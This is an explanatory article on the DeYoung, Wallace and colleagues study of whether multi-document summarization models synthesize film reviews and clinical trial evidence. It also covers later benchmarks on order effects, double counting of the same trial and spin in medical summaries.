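# Byron Wallace on whether multi-document summarization models synthesize evidence

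## What synthesis means and how the study measured it

Multi-document summarization is the task of producing one short text from several input documents, such as a paragraph on how critics received a film or on what a set of clinical trials found about a drug. The inputs often disagree, so a useful summary has to convey their overall result. Researchers call this synthesis. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested how well language models do this. They found that the models partly succeeded. The summaries tracked the overall result, but they were too sensitive to the order of the inputs and not sensitive enough to the balance of the inputs. The researchers also proposed generating several summaries and keeping the one closest to the expected result.

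Jay DeYoung, Stephanie Martinez, Iain Marshall and Byron Wallace wrote the paper. Wallace is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, and Marshall is a physician at King's College London. DeYoung, the first author, was Wallace's doctoral student, according to Northeastern University's *Jay DeYoung* profile. The four released the paper in 2023, revised it in July 2024 and published it that September in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

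The study grew out of Wallace's longer effort to automate reviews of medical evidence. *RobotReviewer*, by Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace, describes a tool that extracts key variables from trial reports. Later, in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to write a review's conclusions from the abstracts of its trials. They hired a doctor to rate the summaries that five versions of the system wrote for 100 reviews. The doctor found 88 to 97 of each version's summaries fluent, but only 34 to 54 showed moderate to strong factual agreement with the conclusions that human reviewers had written.

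### Why synthesis is more than counting

A systematic review is a structured review of all the trials that bear on a medical question. Many contain a meta-analysis, which pools the trial results statistically into one estimate, and a written conclusion that ought to agree with it. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain that most pooling methods are variations on a weighted average. In the common inverse-variance method, a trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error (SE), which measures the uncertainty of its estimate. If Yᵢ is the effect that trial i found, then

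pooled effect = Σ(Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

Suppose that three trials each find an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. Dividing the effect by the standard error gives z = 1.5. By convention, a result is statistically significant (p below 0.05) only when z exceeds about 1.96, so none of the trials is significant on its own, and a reader who simply counted results would find three against an effect and none in favor. Each trial has a weight of 25, so pooling them leaves the effect at 0.3 but reduces the standard error to 1/√75, or about 0.115. That raises z to about 2.6, which is significant.

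Counting significant trials can also suggest an effect when the pooled result is not significant. For example, two small trials might each find an effect of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3, while a large trial finds no effect with a standard error of 0.1. Two of the three are significant, but the large trial has nine times the weight of either small one. The same formula gives a pooled effect of about 0.11 with z about 1.2, which is not significant.

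Films are simpler because every critic counts equally, so the overall result is the share of reviews that are positive. In the paper's examples, a summary of the reviews of *Gigli* should make clear that critics panned it, and a summary for *The Fifth Element* should convey that critics disagreed about it.

### The formal definition

DeYoung and colleagues put both cases into one notation. For film or medical question i, Xᵢ is the set of inputs and xᵢⱼ is the jth of them. Each input has a hidden property zᵢⱼ, such as a critic's sentiment or a trial's treatment effect, which a reader has to infer from the text. An aggregation function G combines these values into the correct overall value zᵢ:

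zᵢ = G(Zᵢ) = (1 / |Xᵢ|) Σⱼ αᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here Zᵢ is the collection of hidden values, |Xᵢ| is the number of inputs and αᵢⱼ is the weight of input j. If every weight is 1, and z is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, the formula gives the share of positive reviews. If the weights are proportional to 1/SE² and average to 1, it gives the pooled effect of a meta-analysis. The generated summary, ŷᵢ, also conveys a value of the property, and synthesis requires this value to match zᵢ. Shuffling the inputs should therefore not change the value, while changing their balance should. The authors tested each separately.

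The definition is narrow because it concerns one property at a time and weights trials by precision, not by how well they were run. A summary could therefore match the pooled result and still overstate the evidence from a set of badly run trials. Wallace and colleagues had described good review conclusions as "critical" summaries, whose writers recognize spin in trial reports and emphasize the strongest evidence.

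### Why word overlap is a poor test

The usual way of training a summarizer does not directly reward synthesis. Developers join the inputs into one string, x, and adjust the model so that it assigns a high probability to each successive word of the reference summary, the human-written summary that comes with the inputs. Training maximizes Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), where yₜ is the word or word fragment at position t. This sum gives the word that determines the summary's verdict no more weight than any other word.

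ROUGE, the standard family of scores for summaries, has the same flaw. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between a summary and the reference. If the reference is "The evidence shows that ibuprofen is effective for migraine in children," a summary that inserts "not" before "effective" reverses the finding but still scores about 0.96 out of 1. The accurate summary "Ibuprofen relieves childhood migraine" scores only about 0.27.

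This is a problem in practice too. The five versions that Wallace and colleagues compared had nearly identical test-set scores (0.265 to 0.269) on ROUGE-L, a variant that also takes word order into account, although the doctor's ratings of their accuracy differed widely. Across all 500 rated summaries, higher ROUGE-L was only weakly associated with better factual ratings, and not to a statistically significant degree (p ≈ 0.18).

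DeYoung and Wallace also co-wrote a larger comparison, *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023). The team had two annotators with biomedical training judge 100 summaries from each of six systems, most of them entries in a 2022 competition on summarizing medical reviews. The system that ranked first on ROUGE ranked last on whether its summaries reported the same direction of effect as the reference, and the best system on direction ranked fourth on ROUGE. Five raters also compared summaries in pairs, and the system they preferred overall ranked fifth on ROUGE. Rankings of so few systems can change easily, so these reversals are weaker evidence than the correlation between ROUGE and agreement on direction across individual summaries, which was 0.007.

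### The two datasets

A direct test of synthesis needs inputs whose overall result is already known, and the authors found two such collections. The first comes from Rotten Tomatoes, which collects film reviews, and covers 9,095 films and about 244,000 reviews. A typical film has around 27 short reviews and a reference summary, about as long as one review, written by a member of the site's staff. Each film also has a Tomatometer score, the share of its critic reviews that staff count as positive, which the study used as the correct overall value.

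The second collection holds about 2,600 systematic reviews, covering some 16,500 trials, from the Cochrane Collaboration, an international non-profit that helps health-care providers base decisions on evidence. The inputs are fewer and much longer than in the first collection. A typical review has about seven trials, with around 450 tokens (words or word fragments) for each. The reference summary is the reviewers' written conclusion, and the correct overall value is a yes or no for whether the meta-analysis found a significant effect (p < 0.05). This target is coarser than the weighted mean in the formal definition because it leaves out the effect's size and direction.

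### How well the instruments work

Summaries are not scored for the property of interest, so the authors needed a measurement model for each collection, a separate classifier or regressor that estimates the property from a text. For films, they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model by current standards, on snippets of film criticism that people had scored for sentiment. When they checked it on the human-written summaries, its estimates reached an R² of 0.696 against the Tomatometer, accounting for about 70 percent of the variation in the true scores. The mean squared error was 0.022, so a typical estimate misses by around 15 points on the 100-point scale.

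The unexplained 30 percent could come from errors in BERT's scoring of the summaries or from staff writers conveying a somewhat different verdict from the Tomatometer's, and R² cannot separate the two. A model might therefore score above 0.696 simply because its verdicts are blunter than the staff writers' and so easier for BERT to grade.

The medical instrument is much weaker. The authors used RobotReviewer to decide whether a text reports a significant effect. Its answers for the human-written conclusions matched the meta-analysis 68.6 percent of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.577. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each class, then averages those scores so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The authors call this performance "reasonable (if weak)", which may be generous. Between 65 and 69 percent of the Cochrane reviews, depending on the data split, found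 no significant effect, so a rule that always answered "no" would be about as accurate. But that rule would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.4, which indicates that RobotReviewer detects some signal.

RobotReviewer misclassified one of the paper's examples, a review of ibuprofen for children with migraine. The meta-analysis found a significant effect, and the reviewers wrote that "low quality evidence from two small trials" shows that ibuprofen appears to improve pain freedom. RobotReviewer classified their conclusion as reporting no significant difference. The reviewers' cautious wording, which is normal in Cochrane reviews, may well have caused the error.

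The classifier's method comes from *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), which built a two-step system. The first step picks out the sentence in a trial report that contains the evidence, and the second decides whether that sentence reports a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. The system reached a macro-F1 of 0.780 when given the clinical question (which treatment, compared with what, for which outcome), but only 0.510 without it. Most of that drop came from choosing the wrong sentence, since the second step still scored about 0.80 without the question when the researchers gave it the right sentence. Choosing should be easier in a short conclusion, which has fewer sentences. But a conclusion can also cover several outcomes with different results, and the 2023 study takes a single answer from the whole text.

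Some evidence suggests that such classifiers follow human judgment poorly. Wallace and colleagues built an automatic score from a similar classifier, which also merged increases and decreases, and compared it with the doctor's ratings of factual accuracy. The relationship was statistically significant, but the score explained only 5 percent of the variation (R² = 0.05). Unreliable ratings may partly explain the weak relationship. When Marshall rated a random subset of the same summaries, the two doctors' factuality scores agreed hardly better than chance. In the competition data, Wang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a related score and human judgments of direction.

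So neither measurement model can reliably judge an individual summary, and the medical one would be a poor guide even to a small group of them. Comparisons over hundreds of summaries are more reliable, because the same model scores the human and machine versions and its random errors tend to average out. That argument fails if the model errs more often on one kind of prose than on the other. The researchers kept the training data for both measurement models separate from the two collections, so that the human summaries would not benefit from being familiar text. This does not address differences in style, and a machine summary that opens by stating flatly that a treatment works is easier to classify than a human one that hedges. Small gaps also mean little, because on the 360 reviews in the medical development set, chance alone can move an accuracy near 69 percent by about five points either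 way.

Better tools for this now exist. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, reports a macro-F1 of 0.925 on the *Evidence Inference 2.0* test questions for a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model distinguishes increases from decreases and gives each answer a probability that closely matches how often such answers are right. Someone grading summaries could use those probabilities to pick out doubtful cases for a human to check. However, the score is for trial articles paired with a specific question, so the model would need a separate test on the hedged conclusions of Cochrane reviews.

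### The models under test

The study covered three groups of summarizers, all from 2023 or earlier. The largest group consisted of transformers, the neural network design behind current language models, that the authors fine-tuned on each collection. These were Pegasus, Longformer, PRIMERA, and several sizes of T5 and Flan-T5. Only PRIMERA was designed specifically for multi-document summarization. For each model, the authors kept the version with the best score on held-out data by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap.

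A second group of models came from research on summarizing opinions, mostly product reviews. PlanSum, AceSum and REFLECT write new text, while QT selects representative sentences from the inputs. The authors ran QT only on film reviews, because a sentence from a trial abstract looks little like a systematic review's conclusion.

The last model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which received instructions and one worked example instead of fine-tuning. The authors adjusted the instructions after looking at its output for five training cases. When they asked GPT-4 to summarize a film's reviews, it summarized each review in turn and gave no overall verdict. Their final instructions told it to act as a professional critic and write an "opinionated summary" in its own words.

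## How ordinary summaries compare with the known overall result

The most direct test of synthesis uses unaltered inputs. A system summarizes all of a film's reviews, or all the trials in a Cochrane review, and the measurement model estimates the overall result that the summary conveys. DeYoung and colleagues compared these estimates with Tomatometer scores for 15 systems on films, and with meta-analysis results for 14 systems on medical reviews. The table shows some of their results. Its last row, which is not from the paper, gives the scores for always answering "no effect", whatever the trials found.

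| Source of the summaries | Films: R² | Films: ROUGE-1 | Medical: macro-F1 | Medical: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.697 | n/a | 0.577 | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.166 | 0.628 | 64.0% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.487 | 60.8% |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.254 | 0.526 | 64.4% |
| Pegasus | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.568 | 71.4% |
| PlanSum | 0.245 | 0.160 | 0.414 | 68.3% |
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.532 | 55.0% |
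| Always "no effect" | n/a | n/a | 0.41 | 68.6% |

### Films

On films, the summaries from every system except GPT-4 tracked critical opinion less closely than the human summaries did. The best of these systems, Flan-T5-XL and PRIMERA, reached an R² of about 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the human summaries. Larger models were not reliably better. Flan-T5-Large scored 0.484, while the smaller Flan-T5-Base scored 0.597.

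AceSum and PlanSum were among the worst performers, even though they were designed to summarize opinions. DeYoung and colleagues kept most of these systems' original settings, so poor tuning may partly explain their poor results. QT, which copies representative sentences from the reviews, did much better at 0.592. That score may overstate its performance, because its output closely resembles the review snippets that BERT was trained on.

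GPT-4 reached 0.808, well above the human summaries. The authors were "not entirely sure why" and suggested length as a possible reason, since GPT-4's summaries averaged 133 tokens and the human ones 31. A longer summary could state its verdict more than once, which would give BERT more text to measure. The request for an "opinionated summary" may also have helped, since BERT measures opinion.

GPT-4 may also have learned the answers during training. The prompt gave each film's title, and training on large amounts of web text probably taught the model the reputations of many films. GPT-4's score fell sharply when the researchers removed some of the reviews, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

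BERT could estimate the Tomatometer score more accurately from GPT-4's summaries than from the staff writers'. That is impressive given that GPT-4 was not fine-tuned for the task, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 weighed the reviews better than a person would. A fairer comparison would use summaries of the same length and films released after GPT-4's training data ends.

A developer who chose a system by ROUGE-1 would have passed over GPT-4, because its 0.166 was the third-lowest score of the 15. QT had the lowest, 0.122, although it tracked the Tomatometer almost as well as PRIMERA did. ROUGE-1 was more useful for comparing the nine fine-tuned transformers, since those with higher scores generally had a higher R². These models all learned to imitate the same staff writers, so differences in style probably distort the comparison less.

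### Why accuracy misleads on the medical reviews

The human conclusions have exactly the same accuracy as the rule that always predicts "no effect," since only 113 of the 360 reviews in the development set (31.4 percent) report a significant effect. However, their macro-F1 scores differ. For the "no effect" class, the rule has a precision of 0.686 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.686 / 1.686, or about 0.81. Its F1 for the "effect" class is zero, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41.

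PlanSum's scores almost match the rule's. They would result if RobotReviewer classified only three of PlanSum's 360 summaries as reporting an effect, and only one of those correctly. Judged by accuracy, though, PlanSum looks about as good as the human reviewers and better than GPT-4.

The same problem appears in *TRIALPANORAMA* (2025), a benchmark built from a large database of clinical trials. On its multiple-choice questions about the conclusions of 1,000 reviews, two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, had nearly identical accuracy (72.8 and 72.7 percent), but their macro-F1 scores were 0.652 and 0.538.

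DeYoung and colleagues concluded from the macro-F1 scores that human authors again synthesized better than every model except GPT-4. The evidence for this is weak, because Pegasus scored 0.568 and Flan-T5-Large 0.556, against 0.577 for the human conclusions, and gaps that small could easily be chance with 360 reviews. The ranking also differs from the one for films, where Flan-T5-XL was the best fine-tuned model rather than one of the worst.

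The human score is suspiciously low. The published accuracy and macro-F1 imply that RobotReviewer classified 64 of the human conclusions as reporting an effect, 32 of them correctly, and missed the other 81 reviews with a significant result. Cochrane's reviewers are unlikely to have left out their own main finding that often, so most of these misses are probably measurement errors.

The same arithmetic suggests that GPT-4's score of 0.628 is less impressive than it looks. If its reviews had the usual share of significant results, RobotReviewer classified about half of its summaries as reporting an effect, when fewer than a third of the meta-analyses had found one. GPT-4 would then have conveyed roughly three-quarters of the effects that the meta-analyses found, but also reported an effect in about 40 percent of the reviews that had found none. The authors thought its score might owe something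 to "strong, direct, clear initial statements of treatment effectiveness," though such statements can also overstate weak evidence.

### Judging conclusions without a classifier

In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib and colleagues (2023), including Marshall and Wallace, had medical experts judge GPT-3's summaries directly. The experts found that the model summarized single trials faithfully but struggled to aggregate the findings of several, which suggests that its main difficulty was combining results rather than reading them.

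Expert judgment is slow and expensive. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) replaces written summaries with questions that a program can mark. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Annotators turned individual findings from the reviews' abstracts into questions about how an outcome compares between two treatments. The model receives the studies behind each finding, in full where openly available and as abstracts otherwise. It gives its reasoning and then picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

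The annotators also checked that each question could be answered from these texts. They generally kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75 percent of the weight in the review's analysis. A wrong answer is therefore less likely to be due to missing information.

The first version, by Polzak and colleagues (2025), covered 24 models, and the 2026 version added one more. DeepSeek V3 did best with 62.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.4 percent, a difference well within the margin of error of about six points. Neither models designed to reason at length nor models with extra medical training were consistently better.

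For comparison, three clinicians answered 20 questions each, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 71.7 percent. The paper concludes that the models lag behind experts. That may be true, but with so few questions, the clinicians' nine-point lead could be due to chance.

DeepSeek V3's accuracy depended heavily on whether the individual studies agreed with the review. It answered 92.5 percent of questions correctly when every study on its own supported the review's answer, but only 41.2 percent when none did. In one of the paper's examples, three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders each found no significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. The pooled result favored continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). A model answered "no difference" because survival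 was similar in all three trials, in effect counting the results instead of pooling them.

The contrast between 92.5 and 41.2 percent is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 to decide which answer each study supported. When a question has only one study, that decision and the final answer both come from the same model reading the same text, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Two clinicians who repeated part of the exercise agreed with DeepSeek V3's decisions 74 percent of the time. But the other models, which had no part in those decisions, were also more accurate when agreement was higher, so the direction of the finding is more certain than its size.

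### Reluctance to answer "uncertain"

All the models did poorly when the correct answer was "uncertain effect." They seldom chose it, and the better ones often confused it with "no difference." To a doctor, "no difference" is a finding about the treatments, while "uncertain effect" means that the evidence is too weak to support a finding.

One such question compared daily Covid testing with ten days of isolation for school contacts of infected people. The only trial found similar rates of symptomatic infection, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference." Cochrane's reviewers had judged the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models in the first version answered this question incorrectly, even with access to the full trial report.

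DeepSeek V3 sometimes answered "uncertain effect," but not always correctly. In two of the published examples, it gave this answer because trials, or analyses within a trial, disagreed, whereas the reviewers had pooled the trials and found no difference. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the model treats disagreement as uncertainty and overlooks uncertainty that comes from poor data.

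The researchers tried prompting the models to summarize each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. Accuracy still depended on how certain the reviewers had been, and DeepSeek V3's overall score dropped by nearly 20 points.

Some of the confusion may come from the reference labels. The annotators used the label "no difference" both when reviewers wrote that there was no difference and when they wrote that there was no *significant* difference. The second phrase can describe a small, inconclusive trial, so the correct label depended partly on how the reviewers worded their conclusion.

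MedEvidence has other limits as a test of synthesis:

- No model reached 60 percent even on questions with a single study. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in appraising evidence as a Cochrane reviewer would, and not only in combining it.
- The program accepted only exact answers. In one case it rejected a correct "lower" from DeepSeek V3 because the model had put the word in bold. Several weaker models failed to give a valid answer more than 40 percent of the time.
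- The benchmark covers only reviews with 12 or fewer references, all with abstracts in the PubMed database. Larger reviews may be harder.
- Choosing one of five answers is easier to mark than a written conclusion, but a model that chooses correctly might still write a misleading summary.

### Where newer models stand

All the models in the MedEvidence paper date from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), an early comparison with a newer generation, found that GPT-5 beat the much smaller and older GPT-4o-mini by only 2 to 6 percent on questions from Cochrane reviews. But GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 50 percent for reviews with fewer than 10 citations to nearly 80 percent for those with more than 100. This suggests the questions tested memory of well-known findings more than synthesis.

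The best evidence on current models comes from a harder task. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems a Cochrane review's question and had them search the web for studies and write a conclusion. The main comparison used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. Because a system could find the published review and copy its answer, the researchers also ran a "clean-room" version, in which a filter removed Cochrane pages and any search results dated after the review.

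The researchers scored each conclusion by using language models to break it into single facts and check them against the review. Precision is the share of facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If the review supports five of a conclusion's ten facts and contradicts one, the precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the system's version covers, and F1 combines precision and recall.

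The best of the eight systems in the main comparison, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had a clean-room F1 of 0.337. GPT-5.1 scored 0.300. Newer models have improved, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reaching 0.411 in a later update, but no model exceeded 0.49 on clean-room precision, recall or F1.

In these figures, a true statement lowers precision if the review does not support it, and a sound conclusion lowers recall if it emphasizes different facts. The figures therefore do not show that the systems are wrong most of the time, and they are not comparable with the percentages from MedEvidence. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 under the same procedure. That score is a check on the scoring but not a fair human benchmark, because a second team of experts working independently would presumably score lower.

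Contradictions are more worrying than omissions. Depending on the system, 45 to 84 percent of conclusions in the main comparison contained at least one fact that the Cochrane review contradicted. When Jung and colleagues examined 20 logs in detail, they found failures of synthesis in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in only 6. Some systems overstated evidence that the reviewers called very uncertain, and others gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they retrieved.

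Access to the published review did not eliminate these errors. The researchers also tested consumer products without the clean-room filter. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, did best with an F1 of 0.522, yet about half of its conclusions contradicted the Cochrane review on at least one fact. The share was 56 percent for Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

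## What happens when the inputs are reordered or changed

A summary can match the overall result even if the model did not work that result out from the inputs, since it might have learned a film's reputation during training, for example. DeYoung and colleagues therefore ran two controlled experiments on the same collections. In one, they shuffled the inputs, which should not change a summary's overall message. In the other, they removed some inputs to change the correct message and checked whether the summaries changed with it.

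### Shuffling the inputs

The authors put each film's reviews, or each medical question's trials, in 100 random orders. They generated a summary from each order and used the measurement model to estimate the summary's overall result. To save money, they gave GPT-4 only ten orders for each of 100 input sets.

For films, they subtracted the average sentiment of a film's summaries from the sentiment of each summary. If BERT scores three summaries of a film at 50, 60 and 70 on a 100-point scale, the average is 60 and the differences are −10, 0 and 10. They then combined the differences for all films into one histogram per model. For a model unaffected by input order, every difference would be zero. They found a "relatively wide spread" but did not quantify it.

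Medical conclusions have only two values in this study, effect or no effect, so the authors measured their consistency with entropy. Let p be the share of a review's summaries that RobotReviewer classifies as reporting a significant effect. The entropy, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If every order leads to the same conclusion, p is 0 or 1 and the entropy is 0. If half the orders lead to "effect" and half to "no effect," the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. Even if only 10 orders out of 100 disagree with the rest, the entropy is already 0.47 bits. Wallace and his coauthors calculated it only for reviews whose meta-analysis had found a significant effect, and found that reordering the trials could reverse a summary's conclusion.

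Entropy measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that wrongly reported "no effect" in every order would score a perfect 0. This probably explains some of the apparent stability of PlanSum, one of three systems that varied less than the others. RobotReviewer found an effect in almost none of PlanSum's ordinary medical summaries, which left few conclusions to reverse. QT is stable by design because it ignores the order of sentences when selecting them.

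GPT-4 was the third, and the authors attributed its stability to the overall quality of its output. But they tested it with only ten orders per review, which makes rare reversals easy to miss. If a model reverses its conclusion in 5 percent of orders, a test with ten orders will show no reversal about 60 percent of the time, while a test with 100 orders will almost always show at least one. GPT-4's medical conclusions would therefore look more consistent than other models' even if they were equally sensitive to order.

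GPT-4 could also look less consistent than it is because it normally chooses its words partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different summaries. The paper describes no control in which GPT-4 summarized the same inputs several times in the same order, which would show how much variation comes from chance alone. The spread in GPT-4's results therefore combines the effects of order and chance. The fine-tuned transformers do not have this problem because they used beam search, which looks for the most probable text and gives the same output each time for the same input.

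Measurement errors add to the spread for every model, because BERT and RobotReviewer can give different scores to two summaries that differ only in wording. The experiment is good evidence that order affects the summaries, but it probably overstates how much their message changes for a human reader.

### Order effects in newer models

More recent evidence suggests that order still matters, but less than it used to. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, assembled 40 sets of three news articles of similar length about abortion: one in favor of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. The overviews were closest to whichever article came first, by about 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Similarity to the second and third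 articles did not differ significantly. Random variation in wording is an unlikely explanation, because it would not consistently favor the first article.

But the effect was small, and Ma found no significant effect of position on word overlap or on factual consistency with the articles. The study also measured how similar the overview was to each article, not what overall conclusion it conveyed, so an overview could borrow more language from the first article and still represent all three fairly.

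Order matters little when a model only has to find a fact. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document between five positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions, whereas earlier research had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. DeepSeek models were less affected by position when they reasoned at length before answering. These results make large order effects less likely in current models, but do not rule them out for synthesis, because a model might find every trial in a long input and still give the first one too much weight.

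### Removing film reviews

In the second experiment, DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10 percent of the positive reviews, then 20 percent, and so on until none remained, while keeping all the negative ones. Then they did the same to the negative reviews, keeping all the positive ones. If a film has ten reviews of each kind, deleting five positive reviews leaves 5 out of 15, so the positive share falls from 50 to 33 percent.

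Ideally, a graph of the summaries' sentiment against the share of positive reviews would have a slope of 1, so a 17-point fall in the share would lower the sentiment by 17 points. With a slope of 0.5, the sentiment would fall by only 8 or 9. The human-written summaries had a slope of 1, but this came from comparing different films, since nobody wrote new summaries for the altered sets of reviews. The models' slopes were generally flatter. Their summaries tended to switch between low and high sentiment, and only a large change in the reviews changed the verdict substantially.

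The paper also reports an R² for each system on the altered sets. For most systems, it is almost exactly the square of the correlation between the reviews' sentiment and the summary's, so it measures how reliably the verdicts follow the reviews, while the slope measures how far they move. A model whose verdicts always moved exactly half as far as they should would still have an R² of 1.

### Removing trials

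For the medical collection, the authors used 139 reviews with conflicting trials. They ordered the trials by weighted effect size, then removed some so that the pooled result should change from significant to not significant, or the reverse.

In the earlier example, two small trials each found an effect of 0.6, a large trial found none, and the pooled effect was not significant. Removing the large trial raises the pooled effect to 0.6 and z to about 2.8, so the correct conclusion changes from "no effect" to "effect."

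This is a strict test because significance is a threshold. Removing a trial might move a p-value only from 0.04 to 0.06, which hardly changes the evidence but reverses the correct answer. The authors acknowledged that a model might reasonably express more uncertainty after such a change, but still marked its answer wrong if it did not match the new result.

### Did performance drop?

The table compares some of the systems' scores on the original and altered inputs.

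| System | Films, R²: original | Films, R²: altered | Medical, macro-F1: original | Medical, macro-F1: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 | 0.628 | 0.511 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 | 0.487 | 0.464 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 | 0.526 | 0.533 |
| QT | 0.592 | 0.634 | n/a | n/a |
| Pegasus | 0.530 | 0.499 | 0.568 | 0.452 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.484 | 0.490 | 0.556 | 0.435 |
| T5-Small | 0.441 | 0.447 | 0.540 | 0.560 |
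| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.177 | 0.532 | 0.454 |

The authors concluded that there was a "substantial drop" in performance on both collections. On films, only GPT-4 dropped substantially, from first place to ninth out of 15. No other system's R² changed by more than 0.07, and seven improved slightly.

The medical results fit the description better, though not for every system. Macro-F1 fell for 10 of the 14 systems and rose slightly for the other four. The drop was about 0.12 for GPT-4, Pegasus and two sizes of Flan-T5. The authors describe these results inconsistently, because they first wrote that the scores showed "little difference" from the earlier ones.

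Some of the scores on the altered sets are close to what a model could get without reading the trials. PlanSum's accuracy on these sets was 74.1 percent. If it still reported "no effect" almost every time, about three-quarters of the sets had no significant effect. A model that always answered "no effect" would then get a macro-F1 of about 0.43, almost the same as Flan-T5-Large's 0.435.

The comparison also uses different sets of cases. The original scores cover all the films and all 360 medical reviews in the development set, while the altered scores cover only films with mixed reviews and medical reviews with conflicting trials. These cases are probably harder even when nothing is missing. The paper does not report their original scores separately, so some of the drop may come from the choice of cases.

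The authors guessed that this happened because the models had memorized the original summaries during training, or because removing strongly positive or negative reviews made the task harder.

Memorization fits the film results better. GPT-4, by far the largest model, could have relied on a film's reputation when the remaining reviews disagreed with it. QT can only copy sentences from the reviews it receives, and it had the highest R² on the altered sets, although its resemblance to BERT's training data may again have helped. If the loss of strongly worded reviews were the main cause, the other systems should have done worse too. Nobody tested either explanation. A simple test would be to repeat the experiment without film titles.

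### Counting the same evidence twice

Later studies tested aggregation by adding evidence instead of removing it. A second report of the same trial should not count as a second trial. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, with about nine web documents for each. When the documents all opposed a model's initial answer, paraphrased copies of one document changed the answer more often than different documents did. Copies changed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answer 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for different documents, and the other three models showed the same pattern. However, when answers did change, it took more copies than different documents on average (2.2 compared with 1.4 for Gemini).

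Naphade also found that earlier documents had more influence and that larger models tended to change their answers less in response to documents. The second finding resembles the flat slopes in the film experiment but is not necessarily a fault, because a larger model's initial answer may be better founded and many of the documents were weak.

Medical research has a less obvious form of repetition, because one trial often leads to several publications. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 treats these publications as separate evidence. One of their questions was whether the drug erenumab prevents migraines. The model received the main report of a trial called STRIVE, followed by either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a different trial, ARISE.

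When the researchers asked directly which report came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all 30 attempts, ten for each of three medical questions. But when they asked it to assess the combined evidence, it labeled the second report of the same trial as independent support in all 15 attempts. It did not make this mistake with exact copies.

Double counting can change a pooled result. If a trial has a z of 1.5, counting it twice raises z to 2.1, which makes the result significant. Krishna and colleagues checked only the label and did not test whether the error led to wrong conclusions. They also chose the questions themselves, so the results do not show how common the problem is.

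On two further questions, GPT-5.5 made this error in four of five attempts. When the researchers added study identifiers and told it to group reports by trial, it made no errors and still gave credit to the independent trials. The same instructions did not help two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B.

### Problems other than aggregation

Wallace co-authored three later studies that also changed models' inputs. They found different weaknesses, which could make a summary wrong even if a model combined its inputs correctly.

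The first concerns how models read individual trials. Researchers sometimes describe their results more favorably than the data justify, a practice known as spin. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcomes. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and the other described the same trial without it. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for human experts in an earlier study.

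Asking the models to check for spin before rating the treatment reduced the difference to 1.14 points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. A synthesis that correctly averages overly favorable readings will still be too favorable.

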